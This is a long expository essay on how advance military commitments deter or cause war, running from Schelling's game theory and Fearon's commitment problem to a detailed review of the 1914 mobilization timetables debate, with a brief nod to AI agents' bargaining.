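# What locked-in military commitments show about the dangers of committing early

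## Why states bind themselves in advance, and how that can go wrong

A military commitment is a step that removes or penalizes some of a state's later options, so that others expect the state to act as announced. Governments commit themselves when they sign alliance treaties, station troops in the path of a possible invasion, prepare war plans with few alternatives, or build weapons that can fire with little further deliberation. The usual aim is deterrence, because an attacker who is sure of the response has less reason to attack. The usual danger is lock-in, which means that when circumstances change, a government cannot change an earlier commitment in time or cannot do so without serious harm.

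Advance commitments appear to have helped prevent war in some cases and cause it in others. During the Cold War, the United States kept troops in Western Europe partly so that a Soviet attack would force it to join the fighting, and no such attack came. In July 1914, the European powers had detailed timetables for mobilization, which means calling up reservists and moving an army into position to fight. Many accounts blame those timetables for an inadvertent war, meaning one that no government chose when the crisis began and that arises from the way plans, alerts or commitments interact. It is open to dispute whether the troops deterred an attack and whether the timetables caused the war.

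People who study how AI agents bargain look to these cases because software might bind itself faster and more firmly than a government can. It might also do so in a commitment race, where each party gains by committing before the others. States have tried such tactics for generations, and their archives record some of the results.

### Why giving up options can help

Most of the theory goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he first had the central idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice.

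Two parties may both prefer any of a range of deals to no deal, with nothing in the situation to pick out one of them. Each gives way if it expects the other to stand firm, and each knows this about the other. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a party can settle the matter by making itself unable to give way, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." For example, a house may be worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, he has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's final offer. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all. The seller can see that the buyer will not pay it, so he must take $16,000 or keep the house.

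Governments have rough equivalents of the bet. The oldest is to burn the bridge behind one's own army, so that the enemy can no longer count on a retreat. Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* gives a modern example. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist-held mainland. They could hardly have evacuated under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and probably forced the United States to help them.

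Delegation has a similar effect. A negotiator whose instructions nobody can change before the deadline cannot concede, however good the other side's arguments are. An insurance company's threat to go to court is more convincing than a private motorist's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. A government can also stake its reputation directly, by announcing a position so publicly that retreat would humiliate it. This works only if the audience can see both the opening position and the final outcome. Schelling suggested viewing defense treaties between strong and weak states similarly, as a way for the strong state to surrender "an embarrassing freedom of choice."

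All these devices leave the final decision with the opponent. Schelling called this the "last clear chance," a term from accident law. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver sees it, the second driver has to yield. With a deterrent threat, the state binds itself to fight only if the other side attacks. It needs to bind itself because it would rather not fight even then. When this works, the more certain response deters the attack, so the state is less likely to have to fight.

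Scholars disagree about how well this describes real governments. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), in *International Politics*, argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam because he saw it through microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. Schelling had already conceded something to this kind of objection when he wrote that most real commitments are ambiguous, and that who can make them, how, and whether the other side will notice are mainly empirical questions.

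### An example with numbers

Suppose two sides have 10 units to divide. If their demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it asked for. If the demands add up to more, each side loses 20, which stands for war. Without any commitment, they get 5 each. If one side commits first, visibly, to a demand of 7, the other can choose between 3 and −20, and it takes 3.

Now suppose that the rival may already have committed to 7 without anyone seeing it, and call the probability of this *p*. A side that commits to 7 gets its 7 if the rival has not committed and −20 if it has. A side that waits gets 5 if the rival has not committed and 3 if it has. The expected results are:

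- commit: 7(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 7 − 27*p*
- wait: 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 5 − 2*p*

Committing is better than waiting only when *p*, the chance that the other side has already committed, is below 0.08, so a side that is 90 percent sure of being first should still wait. The threshold is low because a successful commitment gains 2 units over waiting (7 instead of 5), while a collision loses 23 (−20 instead of 3).

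The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for Schelling's prize, presents the same structure as a "mobilization game". Two countries dispute a piece of territory. If only one mobilizes, it takes the territory without a fight; if both do, war is likely. Game theorists call this Chicken. It has two stable outcomes in which exactly one country mobilizes, which are plausible when both can tell whose turn it is to yield. In a third, neither can tell, and each mobilizes with some probability. With the numbers above, that probability is again 0.08, so both mobilize in 0.64 percent of crises. Across 100 such crises, the chance that both mobilize at least once is about 47 percent.

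The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded that the risk of war falls when the winner gains less and the loser keeps more. In the example, a commitment to 6 instead of 7 leaves the other side 4. The smaller prize makes the gamble on being first less attractive, so committing is worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.04.

### Brinkmanship and the fear of surprise attack

If a nuclear power threatens all-out war over a minor encroachment, an opponent may reasonably doubt it, because carrying out the threat would also destroy the state that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed that such a state can instead threaten a risk of war, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The chance has to come from something the state doesn't control, such as a false alarm, a misread movement, or a commander acting on delegated authority.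 If a government merely says it might retaliate and keeps the decision for itself, the opponent may guess that it won't.

Schelling defines brinkmanship, the use of this threat, as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war." He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery toward the bottom. Both parties stand on it roped together, and neither knows exactly where the fall begins. A man in a rowing boat who says "row, or I'll drown us both" is not credible, but if he rocks the boat, his companion may start rowing.

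A modest risk of war can be enough to deter. In the division of 10, suppose a claim of 7 leads to a collision with probability *r*. The claimant then expects 7 − 27*r*, which falls below the 5 from an even split once *r* exceeds 2/27, about 7.4 percent. If deterrence fails anyway, because the threatener misjudged the opponent's determination or its control over its own forces, a risk just above that threshold still gives both sides a better than 90 percent chance of avoiding war. A threat of certain war gives them no such chance. The drawback is that the danger has to be real, and it remains real when the opponent is slow to back down.

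Schelling imagined an extreme version, a box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Nobody can switch it off until the opponent complies. He remarked that making the mechanism more automatic may make the tactic less risky, because the opponent has less reason to prolong the crisis in the hope that someone will lose his nerve. This is true only if the box responds only to compliance.

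War can also come from fear alone. When an armed householder meets an armed burglar, both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Between states, this would be a preemptive war, in which one side attacks because it believes the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players' fears could reinforce each other until a small initial danger became a large one.

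Schelling's first model produced a threshold rather than the gradual spiral that intuition suggests. Each player values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, war begun by both at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each also has a fixed probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both know these probabilities. When the probability is 0.2 on each side, a player expects 0.64 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking, so both hold back and the danger does not grow. If the probability exceeds 0.5 on either side, the other does better to attack deliberately, and the first side, knowing this, attacks as well. Mutual fear therefore either adds nothing to the danger or makes war certain. Schelling also concluded that a state may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because an enemy that nobody can surprise has less to fear.

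### A different "commitment problem"

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell use the word commitment for nearly the opposite difficulty, the inability to make a believable promise. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the division that a war would probably produce. Rational governments might still fail to reach such a deal because each hides its true strength or resolve to bargain better. Or they might find a deal but be unable to trust it, because one of them would later have an incentive to break it and no authority exists to stop it. Fearon called this second obstacle a commitment problem.

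Fearon compared the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. For states, the severity of the problem depends on how much striking first is worth. Suppose one state wins 70 percent of the time if it attacks and 40 percent if it waits and defends, and war does each side damage equal to a tenth of what is at stake. The 30-point advantage of attacking first exceeds the combined damage of 20 points, so no peaceful division can give both sides enough to keep them from attacking. Fearon thought such pure cases were rare. In his view, first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous. He also noted Powell's argument that Schelling's reciprocal fear cannot arise between rational adversaries.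 The two may disagree less than it seems, since the fear in Schelling's own model arises only if there is a small chance of an irrational or mistaken attack.

A preventive war, an attack made now because the balance of power is expected to worsen later, fits the same account. The rising state would promise not to ask for more later, but the declining state knows it will have reason to break that promise once it is strong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces preventive wars, preemptive attacks and fights over strategic territory to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that no promise can offset. In the paper's simplest case, where both sides care a great deal about the future and war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the declining state fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

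Looser commitments would reduce the danger Schelling describes, in which a state binds itself too well, but Fearon and Powell describe states that cannot bind themselves well enough and would need firmer commitments. For example, a more flexible timetable might have kept the peace if a general staff attacked because its timetable allowed no delay. It would make little difference if the staff attacked because it expected to be weaker in three years and trusted no assurance. From here on, "commitment" has Schelling's meaning except in the phrase "commitment problem".

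### Four routes from commitment to unwanted war

Two sides may make incompatible commitments. Schelling imagined bargainers who negotiate by post and are bound by their offers as soon as they sign them. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may be bound to conflicting terms, which makes a sale impossible even though both wanted one. This risk discourages hasty signing, as in the division of 10, but only for parties who recognize it.

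Even a single commitment can be triggered falsely. A state that has bound itself to respond to an attack can end up responding to a radar fault, an exercise or an accident. Making the commitment credible increases this risk. A threat is convincing only if it is tied to something both sides can observe, and they can't observe intentions. Schelling therefore advised tying threats to visible acts, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. But people also carry weapons for other reasons. The more closely a commitment is tied to a visible sign, the more it depends on that sign having its usual meaning.

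A commitment that was sound when a state made it can still fail if circumstances change. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observed that shifts in preferences or technology can upset a stable balance of threats. In the numerical example, a commitment to 7 succeeds as long as the rival will settle for 3. If a new government or a new weapon raises the rival's minimum to 4, the same commitment leads to conflict.

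The other side may also not know about the commitment. A commitment that the opponent cannot see gives up flexibility without deterring anyone. The example of the unseen rival also involves incompatible commitments, but one hidden promise to fight is enough to cause a war if an adversary unknowingly crosses the line that triggers it.

Once any of this has happened, both governments usually want a way out. Schelling pointed out that they may still fail to find one, because each way of undoing a commitment favors one side or the other, and because the state that backs down makes its next threat less credible. The opponent can help by offering an excuse, such as a reinterpretation under which the concession is consistent with the original position. Finding one takes time, and somebody must have the authority to accept it.

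### What to compare across cases

Five features of a commitment affect how exposed it is to these failures. For each, the choice that guards against unwanted war tends to weaken deterrence.

| Feature | What guards against unwanted war | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A confirmed attack, not a warning sign | The attacker can get further before anything happens |
| Who can stop it | Someone can cancel the response until late in the process | The opponent may count on cancellation |
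| How visible it is | The opponent knows the terms in advance | A public position is harder to abandon |
| How wide the response is | Several limited responses are available | A limited response may look bearable |
| How much time it leaves | Hours or days to check facts and negotiate | The attacker can use the same time |

Schelling proposed partly avoiding the conflict by dividing a threat into small steps. If a man means to kick a dog, threatening him with a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it is more believable than threatening one terrible punishment for the kick. Each early penalty is small enough to carry out, and doing so shows that the next one will follow. But the attacker can divide his moves too. If the only available response is a very large one, an attacker who advances in small enough steps may never do anything dramatic enough to trigger it.

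## Archives of the July 1914 crisis: did mobilization timetables cause the war?

In 1914 the governments of continental Europe had few small steps available. Their strongest threat short of war was mobilization, which their general staffs had planned as a single movement of millions of men by rail. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible, Russia took Serbia's side, and by 4 August Germany, France and Britain were at war as well.

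The archives show what each government knew and ordered, sometimes to the hour, so historians can use them to test whether the railway timetables were to blame. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out the current debate, in which the historian Marc Trachtenberg reassesses the evidence and the political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker object to much of what he says. Schuker also warns that governments shaped the record. The German foreign ministry published forty volumes of heavily edited documents to fight the charge of war guilt, and the Bolsheviks printed the Tsar's papers to discredit him. So much material survives that strategists can find support in it for any hypothesis they like, according to the historian Paul Kennedy, quoted in Levy and Vasquez's *The Outbreak of the First World War*.

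### How an army mobilized by rail

In peacetime a continental army kept only part of its strength under arms. When the order came, reservists reported to their depots, collected weapons and horses, and boarded trains to the frontier in a fixed sequence. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 280 trains, according to HistoryNet's popular account of the German plans. The General Staff in Berlin revised the schedule every year. All the corps shared the same lines and rolling stock, so officers could not easily redirect one without disrupting the rest.

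Russia needed about forty days to meet its mobilization commitment to France, according to Schuker. Germany could mobilize far faster, and its planners relied on the difference. They meant to leave few troops in the east, send most of the army through Belgium against France, and turn on Russia once France had fallen. Historians still argue about this design, usually called the Schlieffen plan, and about the wider faith in attacking first that *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes. But if the plan depended on Russia being slow, every day Russia gained before Germany started made the plan less likely to work.

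Germany's plan also left no pause between mobilizing and attacking. The right wing of the army had to pass through a narrow gap between the Dutch border and the hills of the Ardennes. Liège, a Belgian city ringed by 12 forts, blocked that gap and its railways. If the Belgians had time to man the forts and destroy the bridges and tunnels, the whole advance would fall behind schedule. The General Staff therefore planned to seize Liège at once, using troops already under arms, while the reservists were still arriving. German mobilization began on 2 August, and German troops crossed into Belgium on 4 August. Their first attempt on the forts failed, but they took the city on 7 August. The staff had kept the plan to seize Liège so secret that the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have learned of it only on 31 July.

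No other great power had tied mobilization to war like this. Schuker writes that a fully mobilized Russian army could have stood on the frontier for several weeks without acting. Copeland points out that Austria-Hungary and Russia both kept mobilized forces on their common border from December 1912 to March 1913, during the First Balkan War, and the crisis ended without a war between them.

### Russia's preparations, 24 to 30 July

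On 23 July Austria-Hungary, which Germany had promised to support, sent Serbia an ultimatum. Russia's council of ministers met the next day. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, argued that if Russia backed down again, others would treat it as a declining state and challenge it further. The war and navy ministers expected Russia to be weaker than its opponents until 1917 or 1918, but they feared that saying so would make them look like cowards. The council decided to advise Serbia to accept whatever did not threaten its independence, and to ask Vienna for more time.

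On 25 July, a smaller group met with the Tsar and approved in principle a partial mobilization, which would cover only the four military districts facing Austria-Hungary and begin later if needed. At the same two meetings, the government decided on secret measures that would let the whole army mobilize faster once ordered. Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that by taking these steps Russia's leaders "greatly increased the likelihood of a general European war." General Dobrorolsky, head of the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that the war was decided after 24 July. Trachtenberg thinks Dobrorolsky goes too far but agrees with Clark that the measures were important.

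In Trachtenberg's view, the secrecy shows that Russia's leaders understood the danger, since they could have taken harmless steps openly. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. Russia's aim was to get so far ahead that Germany could no longer beat France before facing Russia.

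Russia's hidden preparations could not deter Germany, but German military intelligence found out about them anyway, as Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976. The generals in Berlin therefore grew more anxious to act, while the Chancellor, as late as 29 July, still believed that Russia was bluffing.

Partial mobilization, the more limited and visible step, turned out to be hard to carry out. When the ministers approved it, none of the planning officers told them that it would obstruct a full mobilization later and throw the Warsaw district into chaos. France had its own reason to dislike the idea, because Germany could send more troops west if Russia threatened only Austria-Hungary. Schuker calls this the worst of all possible worlds for Paris.

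Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and bombarded Belgrade on the 29th. Russia ordered a partial mobilization that day. The Tsar also agreed to a general mobilization, then withdrew his consent. When his chief of staff told him that nobody could stop the mobilization, he replied, "stop it all the same." Under heavy pressure, he consented again on the afternoon of 30 July, after Sazonov persuaded him that Germany had already chosen war.

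Russia's partial mobilization, ordered before the general one, had a striking effect in Berlin. When Bethmann learned of it on 29 July, he stopped counting on a Russian bluff. At three in the morning on 30 July he telegraphed Vienna to demand that it accept a negotiated solution, saying that Germany would not let its ally drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration." This is what we would expect from Schelling's account of brinkmanship. Russia's general mobilization began before the demand could have any effect.

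### Moltke's warning

The chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, set out his view of the crisis for Bethmann in a memorandum. The published edition dates it 29 July, while Trachtenberg gives 28 July. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, reasoned as follows:

1. Austria-Hungary has mobilized eight army corps, enough to punish Serbia. Russia is preparing to mobilize twelve corps if Austrian troops march in.
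2. Austria-Hungary cannot fight Serbia with its back exposed to Russia, so it will have to mobilize the other half of its army.
3. Once it does, a clash with Russia is inevitable, and Germany must mobilize to save its ally.
4. Russia will then mobilize its remaining districts, say that Germany is attacking it, and call on France.

Moltke warned of a war that would wreck European civilization for decades. He also complained that Russia, while insisting it had not yet mobilized, was preparing so thoroughly that it could advance within days of announcing mobilization. For Germany, he wrote, "the military situation is becoming less and less favorable by the day." He urged the Chancellor to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk war.

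The memorandum is good evidence that Moltke, the army's leader, foresaw both the chain of mobilizations and the harm it would do. It is weaker evidence that the chain was unavoidable, because he was trying to persuade the Chancellor to act. His third step is the doubtful one, since Austria-Hungary and Russia had faced each other with mobilized forces eighteen months earlier without a clash. Germany's treaty with Austria-Hungary did not make the chain unavoidable either. *Military Doomsday Machine?* (Herwig, 2011) notes that the treaty obliged Germany to help only against unprovoked aggression. Italy, a member of the same alliance, judged the attack on Serbia to be a provocation and stayed neutral.

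### The ultimatums and declarations of war

News of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin on the morning of 31 July. That afternoon Bethmann sent St. Petersburg an ultimatum demanding that Russia back down within twelve hours or face German mobilization. He did not mention that he was already preparing a declaration of war. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and its invasion of Belgium on 4 August brought in Britain.

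A timetable can explain why Germany hurried to attack in the west, but not why it declared war on Russia so early. The German army did not expect serious fighting in the east for weeks, so no railway schedule required a declaration on 1 August. Bethmann told his angry generals that international law required one. Copeland finds this absurd because Germany invaded Belgium unannounced three days later, and he infers that Bethmann wanted to prevent Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a last-minute settlement.

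The declaration might instead have been a blunder by overworked officials. Copeland rejects this, partly because a senior official in the German foreign ministry said that his government's only fear was that Russia would back down. The official said this to a neutral diplomat, who told the British ambassador in St. Petersburg, who paraphrased it in memoirs published in 1923, so the exact meaning may have been lost.

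### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

On the afternoon of 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the mobilization order, and Moltke left with it. Then a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, who had understood the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, to be offering to keep France neutral. Wilhelm was overjoyed. He called Moltke back and proposed sending the whole army east against Russia alone.

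Moltke refused. The usual version of his answer comes from recollections he wrote in November 1914, after losing his command, which his widow published in 1922. As HistoryNet retells it, Moltke said that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised." He warned that the troops would arrive as a disorganized mob without supplies, and that nobody could alter arrangements that had taken a year to complete. The Kaiser answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." Moltke's uncle, of the same name, had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria and France.

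Admiral Georg von Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, recorded the exchange differently in his diary. In the passage Copeland quotes, Moltke says that the army would fall into disarray and lose any chance of winning, and that German patrols have already entered Luxembourg with a division from Trier following them. Then he exclaims that all they need now is for Russia to back off as well. Copeland takes this to mean that Moltke feared peace. Moltke may equally have been venting his distress as he saw his plan collapsing, though even then he was plainly not hoping for a Russian retreat.

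In both versions Moltke predicts chaos but does not simply overrule the Kaiser. Wilhelm ordered a halt to the advance in the west, and Schuker stresses that Moltke had to comply. Wilhelm then telegraphed King George V that mobilization had to continue on both fronts for technical reasons, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. By Moltke's own account, he had already persuaded the Kaiser to let the army deploy in the west as planned and move forces east afterwards. Moltke objected to changing direction in the middle of the deployment, a narrower objection than the popular story suggests. Late that evening the King replied that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

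The General Staff kept a plan for a large eastern deployment until 1913, and Schuker likewise writes that Germany had no alternative program after 1912. HistoryNet is therefore misleading when it says that Moltke concealed a plan for attacking in the east as careful as the western one. The staff had no current schedule for such an attack on 1 August 1914. Moltke's claim that the army could not improvise was plausible, but partly because his own staff had stopped preparing an eastern alternative.

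Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, took the claim as an insult to his old department. In 1925 he published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), which used tables and charts to show that the railways could have done it. Retellings of his result differ. According to HistoryNet, he concluded that the railways could have moved a million men in four armies within ten days. According to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), he concluded that four of the seven western armies could have been on the eastern front in two weeks, by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. Both present him as the railway chief of 1914, but Wilhelm Groener held that post by then.

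Staabs had an interest in the answer, and he had years to work out what Groener's officers would have had to arrange overnight. His book is evidence that the lines and trains could have carried the troops, but not that the staff could have written new orders for hundreds of thousands of men, with their food and ammunition, while the first trains were already loading.

HistoryNet concludes that the war might have been limited to Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia if Moltke had answered differently. This is unlikely, because Grey had not made the offer that the Kaiser was responding to. HistoryNet also says that the Franco-Russian alliance required the two countries only to consult, whereas Herwig says it unambiguously required both to mobilize if any member of the Triple Alliance did. A German army that turned east would probably have had a mobilized France behind it. The choice on 1 August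 was about whom to fight, since Germany would have been at war with Russia even if the plan had worked.

Austria-Hungary faced a similar difficulty when it needed troops against Russia that it had already sent toward Serbia. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, says that turning whole units around made no sense for the railways and would have hurt morale, because crowds had just seen the men off with flowers and brass bands. But officers could have halted the trains and redirected them, getting the troops to the Russian front at least a week sooner. Nobody recommended turning back, the railway office least of all, and according to *The First World War* the chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, seems to have accepted the office's judgment. He treated the schedule as fixed, although his own specialists could have changed it to some extent.

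### The "war by timetable" thesis

The thesis takes its name from *War by Timetable*, a 1969 book by the British historian A. J. P. Taylor. Tuchman had already written that the heads of state tried to back away from the brink, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." Earlier still, David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, claimed that the nations had "slithered over the brink" without anyone wanting war. All these accounts treat the war as inadvertent and, as Trachtenberg observes, clear political leaders of blame.

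The decisions for war look deliberate. Drawing on studies of how each power went to war, Herwig finds that in each capital a group of about five to a dozen men made the choice, knowing that the war could spread. Two of them, the Tsar and the Kaiser, said no during the crisis, but advisers persuaded them to change their minds. The generals pressed hard, but Schuker, summarizing an earlier study by Trachtenberg, says that civilian leaders everywhere acted on their own view of high policy and did not yield to technical demands. Germany is the hardest case. *Military decision-making in Wilhelmine Germany* describes an emperor with almost unchecked power and army authorities competing beneath him, which helps to explain why policy there was so erratic and why a single order from the Kaiser could halt the advance.

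Trachtenberg's deeper objection to the thesis is that diplomacy in the last days of July was moving mainly because of the military measures, whereas Taylor and Tuchman picture military schedules cutting short its progress toward a settlement. Berlin stuck to its plan for a local war against Serbia for weeks, and Bethmann changed course only when Russia started to mobilize. Military measures were convincing because leaders on both sides knew they could lead to war.

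Trachtenberg adds that the same preparations can convince an opponent either that he has to compromise or that the enemy is so hostile that it would be better to fight now than in a few years, when he will be weaker. He thinks Bethmann felt both pressures on the night of 29 July. The outcome could have been different if Russia had taken military steps more slowly, Britain had acted more quickly in its diplomacy, and Germany had shown an interest in a settlement before the last moment.

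This doesn't entirely rule out the timetables as a cause. Trachtenberg accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilization stopped a political process that would normally have led to agreement. Schuker objects that Trachtenberg has returned to the railway timetable explanation he once rejected. Russia could have mobilized and waited, so in Schuker's view the order of the Russian and German mobilizations hardly mattered, except that it helped Bethmann present the war to German socialists as defensive. Schuker is right that Russia's army could have waited, but even a waiting army on the border threatened the German plan, which worked only if Russia was not ready. The two historians disagree less about the railways than about whether Germany would have stopped if it had been able to wait.

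### Did German leaders want the war?

The German historian Fritz Fischer, who worked through archives that the Allies had returned in the 1950s, concluded that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. He argued that its leaders welcomed Russia's general mobilization as a pretext and would have gone to war without it. Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's footnotes and found problems. For example, Fischer played down the Russian general mobilization by quoting Bethmann's statement on 30 July that Russia did not want war and that its mobilization could not be compared with those of western powers. But news of the general order reached Berlin only on the 31st, so Bethmann must have been speaking about the partial mobilization. Schuker calls such lapses small in a work of that scale and thinks Fischer's main argument stands.

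The political scientist Keir Lieber went further in rejecting the idea of an accident. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), he argues that German leaders provoked the war with "eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, and that they expected it to be long and bloody. In his account, they neither lost control of events nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would strike first. If he is right, 1914 was not a preemptive war either, and Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack explains little of it.

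Copeland turns the dispute into a question about how each government ranked the possible outcomes. He agrees with Trachtenberg that mobilization schedules did not force anyone's hand. He disagrees about what German leaders wanted:

| Reading | German preferences in July 1914, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Trachtenberg, as Copeland reconstructs his view | Local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
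| Copeland | Continental war with allies; local war in the Balkans; negotiated peace; status quo; continental war without allies |

On the first ranking, Germany was playing Chicken and risked a great war to gain something smaller. On the second, Germany preferred a great war to any settlement, as long as Austria-Hungary fought beside it, so better crisis management by others could not have satisfied it. Copeland thinks that France and Russia preferred peace, because Russia was growing stronger every year, and that they accepted war only when they believed Germany had made it unavoidable.

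Copeland's best evidence is that Germany held Austria-Hungary back from attacking Serbia in the winter of 1912 to 1913 but pushed it to attack in July 1914. Germany did so even though Bethmann had written in February 1913 that Russia could hardly stand by during such an attack. Copeland argues that Germany changed course because it had finished its military preparations. He also relies on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary. On 8 July 1914 Riezler recorded the Chancellor as saying that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland reads "still" as proof that splitting them was only second best to war. One adverb in a private note is weak evidence for that claim, and Schuker describes the diary extracts published in 1972 as bowdlerized.

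If German leaders wanted a continental war above all, it is surprising that Bethmann telegraphed Vienna in the early hours of 30 July to demand that Austria-Hungary accept a settlement. Copeland and Schuker attribute the German delays to a wish to place the blame on Russia, but Austria-Hungary might have agreed to the demand. The early declaration of war on Russia is surprising if German leaders would have preferred a settlement, since it ended the last chance of one.

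In a 1990–91 article, the political scientist Jack Levy had similarly asked whether the war came from leaders' interests and constraints or from their mismanagement of the crisis. He concluded that the alliances, the leaders' interests and their domestic problems already made war likely when the Archduke was shot. Leaders had only a little room to maneuver, and the constraints on them tightened as the crisis went on. Mobilization timetables fit this account as one of those tightening constraints.

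### What the timetables changed

The clearest effect of the mobilization timetables was to shorten the time for diplomacy. On 29 July Grey told the Germans that if they accepted mediation he could obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary, with Russia's consent. On 31 July he went further and said that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences." Luigi Albertini, in his classic three-volume history of the crisis, thought that Grey had probably not drafted this message when Berlin learned of Russia's general mobilization. He blamed Grey for not having acted six or seven days earlier. That delay mattered so much only because the German plan left no room for another week of diplomacy.

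The schedules also removed limited options. Russia could not easily threaten Austria-Hungary alone, and Germany could not turn against Russia alone or mobilize and then wait. In each case a political leader asked for a smaller step and officers explained, sometimes very late, that it would disrupt the larger one. The officers could in principle have prepared the smaller steps in peacetime. Mobilizing was still compatible with some restraint. France pulled its troops back ten kilometers from the border, partly to assure Britain that it had no aggressive aims.

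The timetables do not explain why governments were willing to fight. Railway schedules were just as elaborate in the winter of 1912 to 1913, when Germany restrained Austria-Hungary and peace held. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia did not order a general mobilization that winter and Germany still had its eastern war plan. Even so, in 1914 governments had made war likely before any train left. Vienna had decided to crush Serbia, Berlin had decided to support Vienna, and Russia's ministers had decided not to give way again.

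Fear of a stronger Russia lay behind the German decision. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, wrote on 18 July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from the fight if the opportunity came. In 1918 Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war," and recalled the army's argument that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later. Schuker regards this fear as paranoid, while Robert Jervis, the political scientist who introduced the forum, finds it not unreasonable. Either way, the fear is closer to Fearon's and Powell's commitment problem than to lock-in, because no promise Russia could make in 1914 would have bound it in 1917.

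The value of a more flexible German plan therefore depends on what Bethmann wanted. If he would have accepted a settlement on 30 July, an army able to mobilize and wait might have allowed the few days needed to negotiate over Grey's proposals. But Copeland believes Bethmann had already chosen war, in which case the same flexibility would only have let him decide when to start it.

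## Studies of planning staffs: why war plans became rigid and offensive

Germany could not mobilize and wait in 1914 because its General Staff had no plan for doing so. The French and Russian staffs also meant to attack at the start of a war, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defense much easier. Political scientists tried to explain this in the 1980s, partly because they feared that American and Soviet nuclear planners were repeating the mistake. They disagree about how much the plans reflected mistaken beliefs, the interests of the officers who wrote them, and what governments wanted.

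### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera blames the belief, which spread among soldiers and civilians across Europe in the decades before the war, that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short and decisive. He calls this a cult because its followers explained away the evidence against it. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, argued that faster guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders; at ten shots a minute each, they fire 10,000 more. Foch did not account for the defenders being in trenches while the attackers cross open ground.

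Van Evera lists five dangers that arise when attacking is easy, or when leaders think it is:

1. States expand to make themselves safer, and they cling to their allies whatever those allies do.
2. Whoever mobilizes or strikes first gains more, which makes preemptive war likelier.
3. "Windows" open wider. A window is a period in which a state is temporarily stronger or weaker than it will be later, and a wide one is a reason for preventive war.
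4. Governments try to present their opponents with accomplished facts, because the gains seem worth the risk.
5. Governments keep their plans more secret.

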